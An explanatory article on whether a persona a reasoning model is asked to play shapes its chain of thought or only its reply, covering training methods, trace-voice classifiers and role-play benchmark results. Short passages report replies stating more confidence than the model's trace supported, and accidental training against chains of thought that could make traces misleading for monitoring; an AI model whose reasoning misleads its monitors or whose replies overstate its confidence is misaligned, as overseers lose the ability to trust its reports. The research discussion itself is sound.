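# Whether a role-played persona extends into a reasoning model's chain of thought

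## What does it mean for a persona to reach the reasoning?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the text before it. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a chain of thought before its answer, in which it sets out the problem, tries approaches and checks them. People also ask these models to play parts, such as Sherlock Holmes, a companion in an app, a dead philosopher, or a living colleague whose opinion they want. When a reasoning model plays Holmes, its reply may sound like him throughout, while its chain of thought may contain notes on how to write him, or a plain solution of the case that doesn't mention him or use his voice.

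It matters whether a persona, meaning the character or real person that a prompt or training tells the model to be, extends into the model's reasoning or only into its reply. A persona that shapes only the reply may be good enough for a game, but this is a more serious limitation for anyone who wants to learn what a particular person would decide. A person's judgment consists in which options she considers, how she weighs them and what she chooses, and a good imitation of her prose can leave all of that out.

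### The trace and the answer

The trace is the text of the chain of thought, and the answer is the text after it that the user is meant to read. The same model produces both as ordinary text. *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) shows how they are separated in gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. A special marker opens an "analysis" channel for the trace, and another opens a "final" channel for the answer. Software uses these markers to send the trace somewhere the user will not normally see it. Other models put the trace between a pair of tags instead.

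The model learned to keep its reasoning separate from its answer, and it can fail to do so. Ronacher reports that some older models, with thinking switched off, wrote their reasoning into a command-line tool and sent it to a destination that discards its input. The order is also not always one trace and then one answer. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* explains that the model can call tools during its chain of thought and resume thinking when the results come back.

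OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers not to show the raw trace to end users, and to drop old analysis messages once the model has given its final reply. In a long role-play, the character's earlier lines therefore stay in the model's context without the reasoning that produced them, so at each turn the model has to work out again how to be the character.

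### What training rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the most detailed public account of how a model acquires such traces. DeepSeek trained the paper's first model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to putting the thinking inside its tags. DeepSeek deliberately did not constrain what the thinking contained.

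For each question, the model made 16 attempts, and the training algorithm took each attempt's score, subtracted the group's average and divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format and 4 reach the right answer. With one point for a right answer, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. That number applies to the whole attempt, including both the trace and the answer, so a correct attempt would get +1.73 whether it was written in terse algebra or in the voice of a sulky teenager. This kind of training therefore changes the style of a trace only to the extent that some styles occur with right answers more often than others.

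Direct pressure on the trace is small, but DeepSeek did apply some when it built the finished R1. One reward measured the share of words in the trace that were in the target language, and a safety reward covered the entire response, including the trace. DeepSeek based the helpfulness reward only on the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the underlying reasoning. The helpfulness prompts included role-playing, so DeepSeek also scored those replies for helpfulness without considering the trace.

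R1's traces got their voice mostly from training examples. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or to avoid pronouns. Before the reinforcement learning for R1, DeepSeek collected thousands of traces, had people and then another model rewrite them in a conversational first person, and trained on the result. DeepSeek describes the motive as "primarily product-driven", saying that users find first-person thinking more engaging, but warns that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. An "I" in one of these traces is therefore weak evidence about whose viewpoint the trace takes. DeepSeek's example traces for non-mathematical questions were also meant to start with the user's situation and the needs behind the request. A model trained on them could easily begin a role-play by thinking about the person who asked for it, and so from outside the character's viewpoint.

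Anthropic reported a similar gap in its post on making the thinking of its model Claude visible. It said users might find the thinking "more detached and less personal-sounding" than Claude's normal replies, because it had not applied its character training to the thought process. It wanted to leave the model free to think whatever led to the answer. This was one developer's choice at one time, and a developer could choose otherwise.

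### Personas, the assistant's among them

A persona prompt instructs the model to play a character and usually comes before the conversation. It may be a single sentence naming a famous figure. Longer prompts add a biography, habits of speech, a scene and the dialogue so far.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, researchers at Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that a model is already playing a character before it receives a prompt. In the first phase of training, the model learns to predict a huge amount of human text. To predict what a character in a story does next, it needs some representation of what that character believes and wants, so it learns to simulate many people, real and fictional. Later training picks out one character, the helpful Assistant, and refines it. The researchers present this as a useful account of current systems but say they are unsure how complete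 it is.

Developers shape that character on purpose. Writing about Claude's character, Anthropic says that training good traits is in many ways a core goal of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Willison (2024) quotes the company's description of one method. Claude writes several replies to a message in line with a list of traits, then ranks them by how well they fit. A second model learns from the rankings which replies to reward.

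A persona prompt therefore adds a second character to the Assistant. The model may stop simulating the Assistant and simulate the scientist directly, or it may simulate the Assistant playing the scientist. Marks and colleagues discuss cases in which one persona acts another, and they distinguish a faithful actor, who sets aside their own aims while performing, from one whose aims affect the performance. A faithful actor's replies might be impossible to tell from the character's own, but a difference could show in the trace.

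We can say only that a persona could reach the reasoning, because nobody has established how models treat their chain of thought. Marks and colleagues leave open whether models treat it as the Assistant's thinking or as an internal computation that helps produce the Assistant's behaviour. If it is a character's thinking, changing the character should change it. If it is closer to an internal computation, there is less reason to expect it to belong to any character.

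### Where the persona can enter

Write *x* for the question, *c* for the persona, *t* for a trace and *a* for an answer. Then

p(a | x, c) = Σₜ p(t | x, c) · p(a | x, c, t)

To find the probability of an answer, we multiply the probability of each trace the model might write by the probability of the answer given that trace, then add up the products. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same decomposition without the persona, and *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) had already treated the chain of thought as a hidden variable to sum over. There are far too many possible traces to compute the sum in full, so researchers estimate it by sampling. Zhou and colleagues also distinguish this probability from that of the same answer when the model skips the trace. The two can differ, so we can't assume that a model will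 give the same in-character answer when its thinking is turned on as when it is off.

The persona *c* appears twice on the right-hand side. It can change which traces the model writes and which answer the model gives after a given trace. An answer has both a verdict and a wording, so a persona could change how the reply sounds without changing the trace or the verdict.

### Three arrangements

In-character reasoning is written in the first person, from the persona's viewpoint. Reasoning about the character works out what the persona would think, say or do, but in another voice, often the model's default voice. In persona-blind reasoning, the model works out its answer as it would without a persona, and the persona affects only the answer's wording.

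In this hypothetical case, a user asks the model to play Dr Adler, a fictional chemist famous for her caution. She accepts no finding until a second laboratory has repeated it, and she likes to say that a result from one laboratory is a rumour. The user tells her that a colleague's laboratory reports that a cheap coating doubles the life of a battery. All three test cells showed the effect, and the experiment had proper controls. The user asks whether the group should build its next project on the result.

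| Arrangement | Trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| In-character reasoning | Three cells. I have believed three cells before, and it cost a student of mine two years. Who else has made this coating? Nobody. Then I know that it worked in one room, and I don't know anything more than that. | "One laboratory is a rumour. Send the recipe to somebody who would enjoy proving you wrong, and build nothing until you hear back." |
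| Reasoning about the character | The user wants me to reply as Dr Adler. She waits for a second laboratory, and here there is only one. The controls look fine to me, but that wouldn't satisfy her. She would say no for now and ask for a repeat. Keep it dry, and use the line about rumours. | "One laboratory is a rumour. Good controls make it a respectable rumour. Have someone else repeat it, then come back to me." |
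| Persona-blind reasoning | The user wants me to reply as Dr Adler. Is the result sound? Three cells out of three, proper controls, a very large effect. That is enough to start a project on, so yes. Now put it in her voice. Keep it dry, and use the line about rumours. | "One laboratory is a rumour, as I never tire of saying. But I have seen the controls, and this is a rumour I would put money on. Build on it." |

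The persona-blind answer uses Dr Adler's phrase and dry tone, but gives advice she would never give. A reader who knew only her manner would probably accept it as hers.

In the other two traces, the verdict depends on her rule about second laboratories. "I" refers to Dr Adler in one and to a model describing her in the other, but this doesn't affect the verdict. Both traces can still get her wrong, since the model may know too little about her or rely on a caricature. But these would be mistakes about Dr Adler, which better information about her could correct. That information wouldn't change the verdict in the persona-blind trace, because there the model reaches its verdict without considering what it knows about her.

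Suppose, with invented numbers for the formula, that without a persona the model concludes in 80 percent of its traces that the result is good enough, and that its answer matches the trace's conclusion 95 percent of the time. The chance of an answer in favour is then 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77. If Dr Adler's rule enters the trace, in her voice or in the model's, perhaps only 10 percent of traces end in favour, and the chance falls to 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.14. If the reasoning is persona-blind, the chance stays at 0.77 whether the model plays Dr Adler, her most reckless rival or no persona.

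That last step assumes that the persona does not change the verdict between trace and answer. A model might conclude "yes" in its trace, begin its answer as Dr Adler with "One laboratory is a rumour", and then refuse because a refusal is the most likely continuation. The persona would then have affected the answer through the second factor, even though it had no effect on the trace. Only experiments can show how closely answers follow their traces.

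The voice of the trace does not show which arrangement is at work. The traces for persona-blind reasoning and for reasoning about the character are both entirely in the default voice, open with the same sentence, and end with the same stage directions. They differ in the middle, where a model reasoning about the character considers what Dr Adler would make of the evidence instead of just what to make of it. Someone who counted pronouns, or scored the traces for how much they sounded like a chemist, would group the two together. Even a careful reading can fail when the model and the persona agree, because both kinds of reasoning then lead to the same advice. A better test is to keep the question, replace Dr Adler with her reckless rival, sample many answers, and see whether the verdicts change or only the phrasing does.

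Researchers have written prompts for role-playing models to reason either in character or about the character. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) has a prompt for in-character reasoning, in which the model is to think privately in the first person, "not as an outside explainer", beginning with the scene, who spoke last, and that speaker's tone and body language. *CogDual* (2025) has a template for reasoning about the character. Its trace opens with "First, I need to simulate", where "I" is the model, then names the character and fills in what the character perceives, remembers, feels and takes others to intend. Both designs also include a "thought" in the reply itself, next to speech and action. That thought is part of the answer and is no evidence of how the model reached it.

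*Thinking in Character* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between two faults of reasoning models in role-play. In attention diversion, the model forgets its role and concentrates on solving the task. In style drift, its thinking becomes formal and rigid where the character's would be vivid. Attention diversion is close to persona-blind reasoning. Style drift on its own is a fault of voice, and a trace with severe style drift can still reach the decision Dr Adler would have made.

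## In whose voice do reasoning models think when they play someone?

Before a user assigns a persona, a reasoning model already has a default voice in its traces. The only character in those traces is the Assistant, and models from different companies seem to handle even this character differently when they reason.

### The planner and the Assistant

nostalgebraist, who writes fiction and comments on AI under that name, has compared the traces of OpenAI's models with those of Anthropic's Claude. Rauno quotes the comparison in a post on the forum LessWrong, *If character consistency between CoT and output blocks matters for character robustness*. Claude's traces read as something the Assistant is writing. OpenAI's read as the work of a separate author who is "dispassionately planning what the assistant character ought to say" according to some set of criteria. This author often writes "I",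 but the tone is very different from the reply's and the perspective isn't the Assistant's.

The passage describes how traces feel to an experienced reader and gives no count. It has some indirect support. Rauno asked people at OpenAI a related question, and they answered that the character of GPT models is fairly robust despite coming from a disinterested planner. This is Rauno's paraphrase of a conversation, but it suggests that people with much better access to the traces did not find the description strange.

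Anthropic's remark that Claude's visible thinking sounded more detached than its replies and nostalgebraist's remark could both be true, though they seem to conflict. Anthropic was comparing Claude's traces with Claude's own replies, while nostalgebraist was comparing them with OpenAI's traces. Claude could sound more detached in its thinking than in its replies and still sound much more like itself than an OpenAI model does. The two remarks may also concern different generations of Claude.

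Neither remark is about a persona that a user assigns. If a user asks for Dr Adler, a cautious chemist, a model that plans the Assistant's lines might plan hers the same way. A model whose traces sound like the Assistant might keep that voice while it works out what she would say. Both models would then be reasoning about the character. A model used to thinking as one character may switch more easily to another, but traces with only the Assistant in them can't show that.

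On Rauno's reading, nostalgebraist objects to the planner because it leaves users little room to shape how the model approaches a problem. Users who write a persona prompt to get the persona's judgment are trying to shape that approach. Rauno thinks the loss is small and worth accepting to keep traces useful for monitoring, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* expresses a similar view in its title.

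A model's trace and answer can differ in substance as well as tone. In close readings of recent assistants' traces, nostalgebraist typically finds doubts about an idea that the reply then presents with great confidence. These observations come from one user's research discussions, which involved no role-play, but they show that someone who reads only the reply can misjudge how firmly the reasoning supported it.

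### Telling models apart by their traces

Lee, Queen and Zou (2026), in *ReasonOps*, measured the manner of 44,662 traces from 12 reasoning models on eight benchmarks, covering mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning. Their program cut each trace wherever a sentence opened with a common three-word phrase. A phrase counted as common if it occurred in at least 100 traces and at least three benchmarks and used only frequent words. The program then grouped the 5,464 qualifying phrases by meaning. Lee and colleagues chose seven groups because that grouping best matched another language model's labels.

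| Move | Typical openings | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating | "let me think", "let me verify" | Starts a new step |
| Qualifying | "hmm", "but the problem" | Raises a complication |
| Grounding | "I need to", "looking at" | Goes back to the given facts |
| Inferring | "so the answer" | Draws a conclusion |
| Hypothesizing | "alternatively perhaps" | Tries out a possibility |
| Backtracking | "wait", "wait no" | Signals a possible mistake |
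| Constraining | "we need to" | States a condition the solution must meet |

All 12 models make all seven moves, which is not very surprising because the categories are so broad, but they make them in different proportions. Moonshot's Kimi models do a lot of constraining, a move whose typical openings contain "we". The two Claude models and xAI's Grok-3-Mini do a lot of grounding.

These differences are enough to identify a model. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on 117 numbers that describe the frequency and order of the moves in a trace, together with the wording of the opening phrases. They left out the mathematics, code and other subject matter, and tested the classifier on problems not used in training. It identified the correct model for 79.9% of traces, compared with 8.3% expected from random guessing among the 12 models.

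They also report a macro-AUC of 0.987. AUC is short for "area under the curve", and it has a simple reading as a probability. For a model *m*, the classifier gives each trace a score *s*ₘ for how likely *m* is to have written it. Then

AUCₘ = P( sₘ(trace by m) > sₘ(trace by another model) )

for two traces drawn at random, with a tie counting as half. A classifier that guesses gets 0.5 and one that ranks every pair correctly gets 1. The macro-AUC is the plain average of the 12 models' values.

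An AUC can stay high even when the classifier can't separate two closely related models. If the classifier perfectly distinguishes one model from ten of the other eleven but can only guess between that model and the last one, the AUC is (10 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 11, or about 0.955, assuming every model has the same number of traces. The lowest AUC in the study, 0.967, is for R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and the classifier attributed 41% of that model's traces to the related R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. So the 0.987 is strong evidence that families of models have recognisable voices, but the accuracy figure is a better guide to how well the classifier separates individual models.

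Lee and colleagues' result supports the claim that each model has a default voice when it solves problems. It doesn't show that the model keeps that voice when it plays a persona, because none of the eight benchmarks involves role-play. The mixture of moves changes even among these tasks, with more hypothesizing and qualifying on hard multiple-choice questions and more constraining on programming problems. Role-play differs more from all of these tasks than they do from one another. The study also can't test nostalgebraist's comparison, because its 12 models include two Claude models but none from OpenAI. Even with OpenAI models, the wording might not distinguish a planner from the Assistant, since both might open a sentence with "let me check".

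The study also gives a reason not to infer a character's judgment from the manner of a trace. Lee and colleagues had a language model examine 1,294 backtracking passages from science questions. In 85.4% of them, the reasoning only rechecked a single calculation or claim, and in 1.6% it abandoned its approach. A trace full of "wait" can sound very self-critical even if nothing important is reconsidered. Dr Adler's caution would have to show in what the trace checks, and the number of hesitations is poor evidence of that.

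### How often traces stay in character

No one has established how often current models' reasoning traces stay in character when a user assigns a persona. Role-play studies that score only the answer can't measure this, because a model can give a convincing answer after reasoning as the character, reasoning about the character, or ignoring the persona in its reasoning.

A useful count would record whose voice each trace is in and whether the persona's beliefs and values affect the verdict. Counting only the voice would detect what Tang and colleagues call style drift, but could miss attention diversion.

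The method in *ReasonOps* could supply the first half. Researchers could train the classifier on ordinary traces and apply it to traces from role-play. If it still identified the models about as well, their default voices would have persisted under the personas. If its accuracy fell towards 8.3%, the traces would have changed, though perhaps only because the task was different. Comparing role-play with ordinary fiction writing would help separate the effect of the persona from that of the task. For the second half, researchers would still have to swap the personas and compare verdicts.

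### Hidden and summarised traces

Reasoning traces are easiest to study in models that anyone can download, because researchers can read every token. With closed models, they can read only what the company shows. All 12 models in *ReasonOps* exposed their traces through an API, so the sample leaves out models with hidden traces.

One LessWrong discussion, *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. A smaller model summarised long thinking traces, but only about 5% were long enough to need it, and users saw the rest in full. OpenAI and Google showed text that was clearly a summary. The discussion infers that later Claude models still mostly showed their real traces, partly because the text feels natural. Natural-sounding text is weak evidence, since a summariser can write naturally too. Summarising even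 5% of traces matters for research, because those are the longest ones, where a model would have had the most room to drift into or out of character.

A summary is especially unhelpful for questions about voice, because its voice is the summariser's. In *CoT summaries should be in third person IMO*, nostalgebraist objects that a first-person summary adds another narrator, whom users will naturally confuse with the assistant. In a role-play, the user might read the summariser's "I" and then Dr Adler's, and never see the trace. The summary might mention her rule about second laboratories without reliably showing whether it appeared in the trace as her own conviction or as a fact about her. If the summary left the rule out, the reader couldn't tell whether it was also missing from the trace.

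Outsiders can read gpt-oss's raw traces, so they can check nostalgebraist's description against at least one OpenAI model, though it may not reason the same way as the company's closed models. They can also test closed models by swapping one persona for another, since this requires only the answers, but the test measures the persona's effect on the verdict and doesn't show which voice the model reasons in.

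### Where a default voice comes from

One candidate explanation is reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. This training can shape the manner of a trace only if manner is related to correctness, and *ReasonOps* provides some evidence that it is. On easy problems, the four moves that push a solution forward (initiating, grounding, inferring and constraining) outnumbered the three hesitant ones by 44.2 percentage points in correct traces, but by only 7.5 points in incorrect ones. This difference disappeared on hard problems. Lee and colleagues could also use the moves and opening phrases to rank correct attempts at a problem above incorrect ones, with an AUC of 0.701, compared with 0.507 for trace length.

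That last comparison resembles the scoring in DeepSeek-R1's training, but the attempts in *ReasonOps* came from 12 different models. The classifier may partly have learned which models are better at solving problems, and attempts from a single model might vary much less in style.

nostalgebraist has noticed changes in assistants' style that seem to accompany reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. R1 shows them and DeepSeek-V3, which did not go through that training, does not. One alternative is that R1 learned the style from the language models that graded its replies in the last 400 steps of training. nostalgebraist doubts this, because the same style appears at several companies, whose graders would all have had to be similar, but admits to having no idea what the real mechanism is. The observation is also about assistants' writing in general and not specifically about traces.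 And since companies across the industry use this kind of training, it could more easily explain what default voices have in common than why a classifier can tell them apart.

The reuse of earlier traces explains the differences better. R1's conversational first person, for instance, came from rewritten training examples. The classifier's mistakes suggest that a voice can also pass from one model to another. The two models it confused most often were built on models from different families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, but both learned to reason from R1's outputs. The classifier rarely confused the Qwen-based model with QwQ-32B, another reasoning model from the Qwen family. In this case, the voice seems to have come more from the example traces than from the underlying model. A voice can still change between versions, since the classifier also rarely confused either model with DeepSeek-R1-0528,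 a later release of R1.

A similar inheritance may have occurred at Anthropic. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes how Anthropic more than once let its training act on reasoning traces by mistake. Redwood worries that such traces could become misleading, and that later models could partly inherit the problem if Anthropic used those traces to start off their reasoning. A tone could spread in the same way, but Redwood doesn't report that any such inheritance happened.

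The remaining explanation is that developers often don't reward a trace for its style, as with DeepSeek's helpfulness reward and Anthropic's character training. Nothing then pushes the trace towards the voice of the reply, so the two can keep differing. Rauno suspects that OpenAI trains its models' replies to present a coherent persona, and sees very little of that persona in their traces. If that suspicion is right, a character learned in replies doesn't automatically spread into the reasoning. Developers could deliberately train the character into the reasoning, but whether they should is a separate dispute, because doing so could make traces less informative about what a model is actually doing.

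Anthropic's training accidentally affected Claude's traces, which could also explain why they sound more like the Assistant than OpenAI's do, but OpenAI has made a mistake of the same kind. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of that episode, which concerns whether the traces remained useful for monitoring, not whose voice they are in. *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* proposes a simpler cause, that Claude's traces are usually much shorter and so look more natural. Outsiders can't separate these causes without knowing how much of each kind of training the models received, and on which traces.

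## Does reasoning before the reply make role-play worse?

Feng, Dou and Kong (2025), in *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*, tested 24 models on six role-play benchmarks and concluded that reasoning before the reply often makes role-play worse. Later researchers have used that result to argue that role-play needs its own kind of reasoning. Scores for answers can't show whose voice the reasoning trace is in.

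Seventeen of the models had no special training in reasoning. Each was tested twice on every task, once replying directly and once after a prompt to reason step by step. The other seven were reasoning models: OpenAI's o1-mini, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and four distilled models trained to reason on R1's outputs. All 24 date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are no guide to how well a current model role-plays. The study is more useful for comparing the tests, since reasoning hurt performance on some and helped on others.

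### Six benchmarks

| Benchmark | Task | Scoring | Models that did worse with prompted reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CroSS-MR | Pick the motive behind a character's behaviour (445 questions, 126 characters) | Accuracy | 16 of 17 |
| SocialBench | Multiple-choice questions about a role's knowledge, style and social preferences, plus recall of earlier conversation | Accuracy, exact match | 11 of 17 |
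| HPD | Reply as Harry Potter | ROUGE (overlap of wording) | 10 of 17 |
| CharacterEval | Reply in Chinese as one of 77 characters | A trained scoring model, on 12 qualities | 10 of 17 |
| InCharacter | Answer personality questionnaires as one of 32 characters | A language model converts the replies to standard answers | 4 of 17 |
| RoleBench | Answer general and role-specific questions in character | ROUGE | 1 of 17 |

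The counts in the last column are calculated from the scores in the paper's appendix, with each benchmark's subtests given equal weight. Feng and colleagues describe the first four benchmarks as ones where reasoning is more likely to lower the score. That is true, but the results on those four differ widely. On both HPD and CharacterEval, 10 of the 17 models score lower with reasoning. If a coin toss decided each model's result, 10 or more would score lower about 31 percent of the time. The average change on CharacterEval is about −0.01, on a benchmark where the best models score a little over 3.

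On CroSS-MR, by contrast, scores fell by an average of 9.7 percentage points when models reasoned before replying. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 56.40 to 41.80 and Gemma-2-27B from 65.62 to 42.25. These drops are much larger than the sampling error, which is about 2.4 points for scores in this range on 445 questions. Only the smallest Qwen model gained, and it scored about 26 percent with or without reasoning.

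Some of the appendix figures look like copying mistakes. In the direct-reply condition only, five Qwen models each have the same score, to two decimal places, for recalling long conversations in Chinese and in English, although the two subtests have different numbers of questions. The SocialBench count could therefore be off by a model or two, but nothing similar appears in the CroSS-MR figures.

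### What the scores reward

ROUGE compares a reply with a reference reply and rewards shared wording. It has several versions. In a simple one that counts single words, a reply of *c* words that shares *m* words with a reference of *r* words scores

2*m* / (*c* + *r*)

Suppose the reference for Dr Adler, the cautious chemist, is "One laboratory is a rumour. Wait." The reply "One laboratory is a rumour I would build on" shares five words with it and scores 10/15, or 0.67, while "Hold off until someone else repeats it" gives her actual advice and scores zero. A reply that ignored the persona but included a good catchphrase would do well on a word-overlap test like this, so we can't infer much about judgment from the losses on HPD or the gains on RoleBench.

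CharacterEval's scoring model gives separate scores for qualities that ROUGE combines, and these scores are more informative than their average. With reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.70 points lower for behaviour and 0.50 lower for diversity, but only 0.05 lower for accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.36 lower for human-likeness, 0.25 lower for fluency and 0.02 lower for accuracy. In these two models, reasoning mostly harmed the way the reply was written and barely affected the accuracy of its facts about the character.

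In CroSS-MR, the model reads a character's profile and chooses the character's motive from a list, so its score doesn't depend on the manner of its reply. Recognising why a character did something is easier than choosing as the character would, and a model can do it without playing the part. But someone who misreads a person's motives will probably also misjudge what she would do next, so of the six benchmarks, CroSS-MR's drops in score are the most direct evidence about judgment.

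### Attention diversion and style drift

To look for the cause, Feng and colleagues read 300 cases in which one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had done worse after reasoning than without it. They sampled 50 cases from each of six benchmarks and proposed two explanations. The first, "attention diversion", is that the model gives less attention to the role because it has to reason at the same time. The second, "linguistic style drift", is that the structured, logical and formal style of reasoning displaces the vivid speech the character needs.

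Feng and colleagues don't report how many of the 300 cases showed either fault, or whether any showed neither, and they never measured whether the reasoning was in character. They also read only the failures, which leaves out the cases where reasoning helped, some of which may have been just as formal. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is also not a reasoning model. It wrote its steps because it was prompted to, and it lacks the training that teaches a reasoning model to keep its trace separate from its answer, so a formal style could spread more easily from its steps to its reply.

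In the paper's opening example, a mild case, Tom tells Jack Sparrow, the film pirate, that his boat has been stolen. In GPT-4 Turbo's direct reply, Sparrow calls it "temporarily misplaced" and promises to get it back. In the same model's reply after reasoning, he decides to steal the ship back, and in o1-mini's, he pities whoever was foolish enough to take it. Feng and colleagues prefer the direct reply, but a reader might rank them differently, since all three sound like a pirate and o1-mini's even includes "mate" and "savvy".

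Style drift fits the CharacterEval scores well and may explain some of the losses on HPD. It can't explain the losses on CroSS-MR, where a correct option earns the point regardless of the style of the reasoning. The remaining explanation, attention diversion, fits CroSS-MR poorly because the whole task is to work out the character's motive, and the model doesn't have to play a role while doing it. Attention diversion also doesn't predict that Gemma-2-27B, which lost 23 points on CroSS-MR, would gain 25 on SocialBench's English questions about behavioural style (from 57.97 to 82.70) with the same kind of reasoning.

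Reasoning may lead a model to choose the motive a sensible person would have in that situation instead of the one this character has. Such persona-blind reasoning would be a real failure of judgment. Alternatively, the scoring program may sometimes have misread the chosen option in a long reply. The wrong answers could help to distinguish these explanations. Persona-blind reasoning would repeatedly produce reasonable but uncharacteristic motives, while misread replies would produce errors with no such pattern.

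### The reasoning models

Feng and colleagues also draw a stronger conclusion, that reasoning models are less suitable for role-play. This conclusion rests on comparing different models, so the table lists each reasoning model beside the nearest ordinary model in the study, with the ordinary model's direct-reply score in brackets.

| Reasoning model | Ordinary model | CroSS-MR | CharacterEval | RoleBench, role generalisation (English) |
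|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | GPT-4 Turbo | 45.23 (53.93) | 2.56 (2.52) | 26.66 (25.93) |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Qwen2.5-32B | 62.02 (61.80) | 2.78 (2.96) | 10.97 (22.29) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 50.11 (61.80) | 2.69 (2.96) | 16.38 (22.29) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 46.97 (59.10) | 2.70 (3.08) | 19.76 (23.08) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | 51.91 (65.17) | 2.63 (2.90) | 17.66 (15.60) |
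| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.17 (56.63) | 2.38 (2.89) | 18.21 (15.29) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None tested | 44.19 | 2.32 | 24.47 |

The distilled models lost 11 to 13 points on CroSS-MR. QwQ lost nothing there, but its RoleBench score halved. It still recognised motives but no longer worded its replies like the reference, as we would expect from style drift alone. However, a ROUGE score as low as QwQ's could also mean that the scored text still included some of its reasoning.

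QwQ's result suggests that the distilled models' trouble with motives comes from distillation and not from reasoning itself. *PersonaEval* (2025), which tests whether language models can tell which character is speaking, reports a similar contrast. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B did only slightly better than its base model, while QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, did much better than Qwen2.5.

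The scores for R1 and o1-mini are harder to trust. On all ten SocialBench subtests, o1-mini scored between 1.5 and 2.5 points below GPT-4 Turbo with prompted reasoning, and R1 stayed within 5.5 points of it. On English questions about a role's knowledge, all three scored between 44 and 47, although GPT-4 Turbo scored 83 when it replied directly. The smallest distilled model, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, scored 86. Three models from two companies are unlikely to lose the same knowledge by nearly the same amount, so a shared problem in the test set-up is a better explanation, perhaps in how the program extracted their answers. Their CroSS-MR scores are also within 3 points of one another, so the same problem may have affected that test too.

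Even perfect scores would leave a confound, because two separately trained models differ in more than whether they reason. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) illustrates the problem with a quality of models' replies that it calls "warm restraint". When the researchers switched reasoning on and off in 11 models, reasoning made none significantly worse and three significantly better. The only large losses appeared when they compared reasoning models with separately trained chat models. Warm restraint isn't role-play, but Feng and colleagues' comparison has the same confound.

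### The same model with thinking on and off

Comparing one model with thinking on and off removes most of this confound, though the switch doesn't always turn thinking off completely. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) notes that Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview still does a little reasoning at its lowest thinking setting, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview doesn't offer that setting.

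Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, compared role-play with and without reasoning in seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They took their scenes from CoSER, a role-play benchmark with 17,966 characters from 771 books. According to *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), models in CoSER act out a scene over several turns. Language-model judges then list flaws in consistency with the story, human-likeness, fidelity to the character and quality of the story, and rate the severity of each flaw from 1 to 5.

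Yi and colleagues scored only fidelity to the character, for 800 characters ranging from moral paragons to villains. Their formula is

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the sum of all the severity ratings, Dₘ is the highest single rating and T is the number of turns the character speaks. One flaw of the lowest severity therefore costs 0.6 points.

| Characters | Thinking off | Thinking on |
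|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.23 | 3.23 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 | 3.09 |
| Egoists | 2.74 | 2.69 |
| Villains | 2.59 | 2.57 |

The decline of 0.05 points, a twelfth of the deduction for the smallest possible flaw, is weak evidence for what Yi and colleagues think may be happening, which is that reasoning makes models too cautious to portray less virtuous characters well. Almost all of the decline comes from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which lost 0.21 points on average over the four groups. The other six models changed by less than 0.01 on average, and xAI's Grok 4 Fast improved in every group.

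In Wu, Jiang and colleagues' *FURINA* (2025), thinking raised the overall score in all eight comparisons. The test covers 20 characters, half established and half newly invented, in English and Chinese group conversations.

| Model | English, off → on | Chinese, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.39 → 13.96 | 45.63 → 52.36 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.80 → 27.27 | 63.10 → 69.05 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22.77 → 31.66 | 59.97 → 69.34 |
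| Claude 4 Sonnet | 36.21 → 36.52 | 44.02 → 46.33 |

The scoring method may exaggerate these gains. A judge model compares each reply with one from a baseline model and gives 3 points for a clear win, 1 for a narrow win, 0.5 for a tie and nothing for a loss. The final score is a percentage of the maximum, so a model that ties every time gets 16.7, while one that wins clearly half the time and loses the other half gets 50. Thinking could therefore raise the score by making replies bolder and less consistent. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3 made more errors about the character or the context with thinking on, which they partly blame on "aggressive response strategies". The test prompt also includes advice on the quality that the judge will score, and a model that thinks first has more opportunity to use that advice.

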